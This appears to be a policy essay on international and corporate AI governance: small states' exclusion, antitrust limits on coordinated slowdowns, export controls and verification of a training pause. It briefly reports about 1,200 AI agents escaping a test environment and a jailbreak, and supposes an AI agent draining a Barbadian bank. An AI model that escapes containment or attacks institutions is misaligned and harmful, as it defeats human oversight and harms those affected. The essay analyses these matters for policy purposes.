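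The Bridgetown call has a similar status to a chair's summary, because it commits only the hosts. Berliner Zeitung could not establish who would formally join it and found no evidence of American or Chinese commitments. Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for the framework.

### States that bear the risk without a say

Mottley argued at the summit that small states often have no chance to influence the rules that affect them. An interviewer asked her whether a laboratory should pay if its AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch", a way to block the laboratory's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and argued that the power to stop a model had to be "a condition of the sale".

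A condition of sale would help if a Barbadian ministry bought access to a model that began to misbehave, because the contract could oblige the developer to cut the service at once. But a bank in Barbados might well be attacked by an agent that a customer in another country was running, and the ministry's contract would not stop that agent. Mottley's demand for payment deals with that case better because it would not depend on who had bought the model.

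Barbados also has fewer than 300,000 people, so a developer could refuse its terms and lose little revenue. A group of countries could put more pressure on developers. In a video message to the summit, Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets. The Call itself does not impose that condition.

Excluded states also know about problems that the leading powers may overlook. allAfrica reports that AI models perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model could therefore pass a safety test in English and still give dangerous answers in Barbados. Gill said that high-income countries had about 500 teams to respond to cyber incidents and low-income countries had six. If only rich governments designed a warning system, they could easily assume that every country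 has somebody to receive the warning.

The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an Indian opinion article, makes the same complaint about Washington and Beijing. It says they are using their dialogue and incident channel to build "a private room for themselves" while the other 191 UN members listen from outside. The article accepts that the channel may reduce miscalculation between them. Its main concern is that they will define an "incident" or a "capability threshold" together and then present the definition to other countries as settled.

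Suppose the United States and China agree that an incident counts only if it threatens the national security of one of them, and an American AI model then empties the accounts of a bank in Bridgetown. Neither government would have to warn anyone, although the attack could be a national emergency in Barbados. A Barbadian official in the talks would probably have asked about attacks on banks.

### The reply from Geneva

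Defenders of small meetings can answer that a forum open to everyone often cannot decide anything. Their best evidence comes from the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. Diplomats have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Any state may join the convention and states outside it can attend as observers, but the parties decide by consensus.

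In 2019 the governments endorsed eleven guiding principles, but they have never agreed on a binding rule. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit they extended the talks again, until 2028, according to an Associated Press report cited by Berliner Zeitung. The talks will have lasted 14 years by then. Armies have continued to develop the weapons during the talks.

The UN's wider forum on AI has struggled too. All 193 members could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also held in Geneva, in July 2026. Consultations beforehand drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Guterres said it was the first discussion of AI for 111 of the participating countries. But the United States took part only at working level, and the General Assembly has authorised only one more session. Tanner and colleagues describe a later meeting where some participants judged the Geneva discussion abstract.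 That meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, so outsiders cannot tell who those participants were.

Some supporters of broad participation want smaller groups to do part of the work. Guterres said in September that a serious summit on AI needed "everybody on board", but also that the countries with the most advanced AI should agree on common guardrails among themselves (Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026)). According to InfoCom, Støre described the G7 and the G20 as more focused forums than the UN.

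The Geneva talks are weaker evidence for closing talks than they first appear, because they combine open membership with a consensus rule, which lets one government block an agreement however many others want it. When the UN General Assembly, which can decide by majority, voted on autonomous weapons in December 2024, 166 states backed further consultations and three voted against, including Russia, which can block agreement in Geneva. A majority vote would have let the other states write a treaty without Russia, but it could not have made the Russian army comply.

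Smaller meetings have not achieved much more on the same subject. The closed American and Chinese talks on military AI have produced one agreed sentence, on nuclear weapons, and a reported understanding that neither government has put in writing. During the Cold War the London suppliers' group also worked by consensus, and French opposition held it up even though it had only 15 members. By contrast, a conference of 40 states completed the chemical weapons treaty by consensus. In these cases, governments' willingness to accept limits seems to have mattered more than the number of states taking part. A small group can still let willing governments proceed without waiting for the others.

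### Signing after the wording is fixed

Sponsors of small agreements often try to make up for leaving others out by keeping the text open for endorsement. The Call for Control gained twelve states this way in two months. The Paris Call, which started with six governments, may have grown even faster. Gill counted 17 on 20 November and Macron counted 18 three days later, although a press report in December still gave the number as six.

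A country that endorses the call late gains a public position and perhaps a place in later meetings. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* quotes Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, as saying that AI's risks cross borders and that more countries had to take part. But a country that signs in November cannot change what the first signatories accepted in September. It can attach its own interpretation, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the SALT arms talks, but no other country has to accept it.

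Countries that stay out can influence the wording more than those that join late, because drafters may soften a text to attract a powerful country but are unlikely to do so for a small one such as Barbados. Stubb wanted the United States and China to sign eventually, and InfoCom reports that he left the form of the new institution open to avoid putting off sceptics of the UN. The organisers also chose not to ask for a slowdown in AI development.

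How much a country loses by joining late depends on which details are already settled. The Call for Control asks states to explore creating an institution and leaves its powers and thresholds for later, so a country that joins now can still argue about the important details. But if the United States and China fixed the definition of an incident before inviting others to join their channel, Barbados might have to choose between accepting a definition that omitted its banks and staying outside the warning system.

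The non-proliferation treaty is a better precedent. Mexico and Sweden had no part in the superpowers' private drafting, but they won changes before the text was final, and Sweden also obtained regular reviews. The Call for Control sets no date for proposing amendments. The sponsors of an AI agreement could give other states a similar say by circulating a draft to those affected and setting a date when every signatory, including the most recent, may propose amendments.

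## How companies change the format

Diplomats developed closed talks for states. A company that joins them cannot sign a treaty, may break the law by making an agreement with another company at the talks, and is subject to a government that can override its promises with little warning. These limits come from company, competition and export law, which rarely affected the negotiators of the 1960s.

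### Who can promise what

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. A 1986 convention applies similar rules to international organisations, but neither convention covers agreements with companies. After Iran nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, Britain argued at the International Court of Justice that the company's concession was also a treaty. The court ruled in 1952 that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation.

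Businesses have come closest to making treaties in the International Labour Organization, where employers' and workers' delegates vote alongside governments on the text of labour conventions. But an employers' delegate represents a country's employers as a group, and only states can ratify the conventions.

A state can also bind itself without a treaty. In 1974 the same court ruled that public statements by the French president and his ministers obliged France to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. A chief executive has no such power. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, the board runs the company and can replace the chief executive. Sam Altman attended the Bletchley summit in early November 2023, and OpenAI's board dismissed him fifteen days after it closed. He returned within the week, after the company had had two interim chief executives.

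A company can change its position even when its leader stays the same. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In November, its chief executive called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), although he still wanted a slower pace and legal speed limits. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic meant only a short, coordinated pause, but a minister who had based a plan on the June offer would have to ask whether it still stood. States abandon commitments too, but treaties usually require them to give notice. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

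### What the companies know

A government in talks with an AI developer gets most of its information from the developer, whereas in SALT each superpower could count the other's missile silos for itself. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reports that Mike Johnson, the House speaker, told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the models to know the details. He concluded that the companies should work out standards alongside the government, though it would be just as reasonable to conclude that Congress needs more engineers.

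Testing models before release closes only part of this gap, because a dangerous model may never be released. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026. About 95 per cent of them ran an internal research model. A government review that starts 30 days before a public release might never have covered that model.

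In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside each company, with access similar to an employee's. They would see how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. State laws will also give governments more information. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and Illinois will require independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

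### When caution becomes a cartel

The main American competition law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds outright, such as agreements to limit output. If a court treated a joint slowdown in AI development as an agreement to limit output, the companies could not defend it by showing that it made people safer.

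A safety argument might not help under the more lenient test either. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap work would endanger the public. The court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI developers more favourably, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had bought nothing from them. A company lawyer could hardly rely on that when private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials do not.

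The risk depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it, and other developers would pause work on similar models, until someone had dealt with the danger. The table is based on Felstead's assessment of several versions of this scheme.

| Arrangement | Risk under competition law | Likely effect on safety |
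|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | Small, because rivals can carry on |
| Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who triggers pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work | Larger, if the important developers all sign |
| Developers sign a pausing agreement with each other | High, because a court may condemn it outright | Larger still, if they can detect and penalise defectors |
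| A law requires the pause | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | Largest at home, because it also covers unwilling companies |

The features that would make a voluntary pause work, such as notifying rivals and penalising defectors, would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the owner of Grok, in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they claim the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed the essay on the day it appeared. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Their case is difficult because praising a rival's proposal is not the same as agreeing to carry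 it out, and none of the endorsements appears to have included a limit or a date.

### Exemptions and safe harbours

Several legal routes give companies only partial protection from antitrust claims. A 1993 law gives joint research the more lenient test and, once the partners register it, limits damages to the actual loss. In 2004 Congress extended the law to standards bodies, but not to the companies that take part in them. The Department of Justice can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, the head of the department's antitrust division, as promising a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern, but his assurance would not stop a private lawsuit.

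Companies that want to share technical warnings can look to a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Anthropic wanted a limited waiver. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The phrase "moat-digging" comes from FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, who suspected that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the largest companies from newcomers. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because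 the law does not forbid it. He is probably right about incident reports and test methods, but his argument is much weaker for a joint slowdown, which is what worries the companies' lawyers.

### A standards body without a government

The talks among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grew out of an essay that Hassabis of Google DeepMind published in July 2026. He proposed an American-led body to test advanced models before release. The industry would pay for it, independent experts and representatives of open-source developers would staff it, and the government would oversee it. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American brokers. Scott Bessent reportedly considered a similar agency under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the idea by telephone.

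Anthropic, OpenAI and Google quietly discussed creating an AI safety standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* disclosed the talks after Amodei's essay appeared, but reported that they had begun before it. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that the three companies needed no waiver to cooperate on safety (Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*).

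By late September the companies had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the authority would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers remained unclear. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Most of this comes from unnamed sources, and the authority appears not to have launched by early December.

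Without federal oversight, the AI companies' body would have neither compulsory membership nor protection from competition claims. FINRA has power over brokers because federal law requires most of them to join, and the SEC approves its rules. Government supervision can also shield rule-makers from competition claims. In 1975 the Supreme Court let the New York Stock Exchange fix its members' commissions because Congress had put the SEC in charge of those commissions.

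The body could also shut out competitors. Makers of steel electrical conduit once packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against one of them. A safety test that only a company with hundreds of specialists could pass might similarly exclude start-ups. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes this complaint about Amodei's plans in general. The complaint would be weaker if the body gave small developers votes and published the reasons for each test.

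### What investors must hear

Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company are already publicly traded. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public too (Constantin, 2026, *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit*).

Under US law, a listed company must not mislead investors, but it need not publish everything they would like to know. It must report certain events within four business days, including important contracts outside its ordinary business, and cyber incidents once it has judged them material. EU law goes further and requires prompt disclosure of inside information, with some room for delay. If a developer privately promised two governments to hold back a model for six months, and its published sales forecast assumed the model would be on sale, staying silent about the promise could mislead shareholders.

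A company about to list its shares has even less freedom. Investors can sue if its prospectus leaves out an important fact, and its lawyers restrict what executives say in public during the offering. In 2004 Google added a *Playboy* interview with its founders to its prospectus because the interview might have broken the rules on such statements. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was preparing to list and promoting a $30 trillion market while its head called for slower progress. A slowdown might shrink that market or protect Anthropic's lead in it. Either way, a firm commitment to slow down would belong in the prospectus.

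Officials in the room also hear inside information. An official who learns that the largest developers will cut back on training could illegally profit by selling a chipmaker's shares.

### Secrets in front of rivals

A trade secret keeps its legal protection only while its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. An executive who explains a training method to competitors without a confidentiality agreement may lose that protection. The Chatham House Rule does not prevent this, because it lets listeners use what they hear.

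Chemical companies could use managed access to limit what inspectors learned, and the inspectors were not their competitors. At an AI meeting, the person best able to understand a developer's safety failure may run a competing laboratory. Competition law gives developers another reason to be cautious, because rivals who exchange release dates create evidence against themselves. Developers will therefore tend to speak in generalities when they are together and save the useful details for private meetings with a minister.

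### An order from Washington

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that governments should have the legal power to block dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later the American government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the company complained that the government cited national security but gave no details. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* mentions a reported jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards.

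The order probably covered foreigners in the United States because American export rules treat showing them controlled technology as an export to their home country. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Online services seldom know their users' nationality, and Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told developers to consider whether they now needed controls to check nationality.

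The company was still negotiating with the Commerce Department on 15 June. Two days later, Amodei joined the G7 leaders for lunch at Évian and proposed cooperation on access to frontier models, according to an unnamed source. He could not have offered the other leaders access to the company's two best models himself, because that decision lay with the American president, who was also at the lunch.

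Outsiders know the terms of the order mainly from the company that received it. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026), an entry in a policy tracker, cites Anthropic's statement and labels it non-official.

Any promise that an American developer makes abroad therefore depends on the US government's permission, even if the text doesn't mention it. In the Paris Call, for example, Anthropic agreed to let independent experts evaluate its models. A second order like the one in June could bar French or Canadian experts from doing so, and Anthropic would have to obey. Foreign governments could ask the US government to license their testers in advance or to countersign a company's promise, but the United States did not sign the Call. Chinese developers' promises depend on the Chinese government in much the same way.

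The episode also showed that a developer can switch off a model worldwide at short notice if the model runs on the developer's own servers. Governments that want a shutdown mechanism can cite the episode when a company calls one impractical.

### People who can walk out

A diplomat who leaks a classified cable may go to prison, but an AI engineer who tells a reporter about a confidential meeting is more likely to lose her job, and other companies are competing to hire people like her. California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a rival, so someone who helped prepare one company's position could be working for another a month later. She would still have to protect her former employer's trade secrets.

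Employees can also put pressure on their companies in public. In 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the leading companies were not "behaving responsibly". In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto credits his resignation with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream shortly before Amodei's essay.

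Organising across companies carries a legal risk. In July senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Subscribers who are suing the companies now cite that statement as an early sign of illegal coordination.

A company's staff can make its promises more credible. A company that secretly ignored a limit on training would have to hide the breach from the engineers who ran the computers, and California's law protects whistleblowers at frontier developers.

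### A constructed example

The companies and figures in this example are invented. The American and British governments want a six-month limit on training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power and in which AI agents design and train their own successors. They invite three developers: Alder, a listed American company; Birch, an American company about to go public; and Cedar, a private British company.

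All five parties may lawfully attend. American companies may even jointly ask their government for a rule that would hurt their competitors, because the Supreme Court treats joint lobbying as protected petitioning. The legal risk comes from side conversations, such as Alder's chief executive telling Birch's over coffee that she will wait if he will. The companies will therefore want a written agenda and a lawyer in the room. If the host allows each party only one adviser, a company will probably bring a lawyer rather than an engineer. Alder and Birch may also need export licences before they show technical details to British officials or Cedar's staff.

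The two governments can promise each other to seek the limit, but neither has a law that bans this class of training run, so their agreement does not bind the companies. Each chief executive can make a promise once the board has approved it, but will want to make it conditional on the other two companies doing the same. That condition makes the promise worth giving, but it is also the part most likely to break competition law.

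The governments might try to avoid the problem by asking each company for a separate letter. This is safer only if each company decides independently. In 1939 the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors after a cinema chain sent them all the same demands in a letter that named every recipient. It did not matter whether the distributors had spoken to each other, because each knew the plan required the others to join. A law imposing the limit would solve this, but it might take longer to pass than the six months the limit is meant to last.

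Verification is harder than it was in SALT. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Somebody therefore has to examine the companies' records. Suppose Birch declares 20 computing clusters and evaluators inspect five of them, chosen at random, each month. If Birch used one cluster for a forbidden run throughout the six months, the evaluators would have about an 82 per cent chance of inspecting it at least once (1 − 0.75⁶). If the run lasted two months, the chance would fall to about 44 per cent. Both figures assume that the evaluators would recognise the run and that Birch had declared every cluster, including any it rented abroad.

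Alder and Cedar cannot lawfully or safely read Birch's records, so the evaluators should report only whether each company has complied. If the evaluators tell Alder that Birch has cheated, Alder can resume training, which gives Birch a reason to comply. But exchanging warnings and penalties also makes the rivals look more like a cartel.

The governments could publish the rule, its dates, the companies' names and the evaluators' identity. They should keep the location of the clusters and the companies' release plans private. Alder may have to correct its sales forecast, and Birch its prospectus, so the ministers can't delay announcing the agreement for weeks until a convenient summit. They would do best to settle the wording of the communiqué and the investor notices together and release them after the markets close.

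### How a host could adapt the talks

A government that chairs a meeting between rival companies has the authority to stop an improper conversation, but its presence does not make an agreement between them legal. In 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices, but the US Supreme Court ruled that tacit approval gave them no immunity. The government may also have its own interests, as Canada would if it chaired a meeting that included Cohere, a company it has agreed to invest in.

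The host could instead meet each company separately. Executives could describe failures and secrets without their competitors hearing, and officials could ask each company what it would accept. But companies could give conflicting accounts with no other company present to challenge them. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, officials needed to hear from both the victim and OpenAI. A minister who carried terms from one company to the next could also become the link in a conspiracy between them, as the cinema chain did.

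An independent technical secretariat could collect the companies' data, carry out inspections and give the negotiators only the results they needed. But it would depend on a small pool of experts. The American Conservative notes that METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, receives money from a foundation whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. It also reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Neither fact proves bias, but an evaluator that could lose such a contract has a reason to soften its criticism. Governments could pay the secretariat from a common fund and choose its staff, but its foreign inspectors would still need Washington's permission to examine some American models.

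Finally, the host could publish in stages. It could announce the date and guest list before the meeting, release any agreed text on the day the parties accept it, and publish a record of the discussion later. Participants could explore compromises in private, knowing that outsiders would eventually see who had argued for what. The length of the delay is hard to choose. The US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after five years, by which time the AI models discussed would be obsolete. A six-month delay would be more useful to the public, but a company in the middle of a product launch or a lawsuit would probably say much less.
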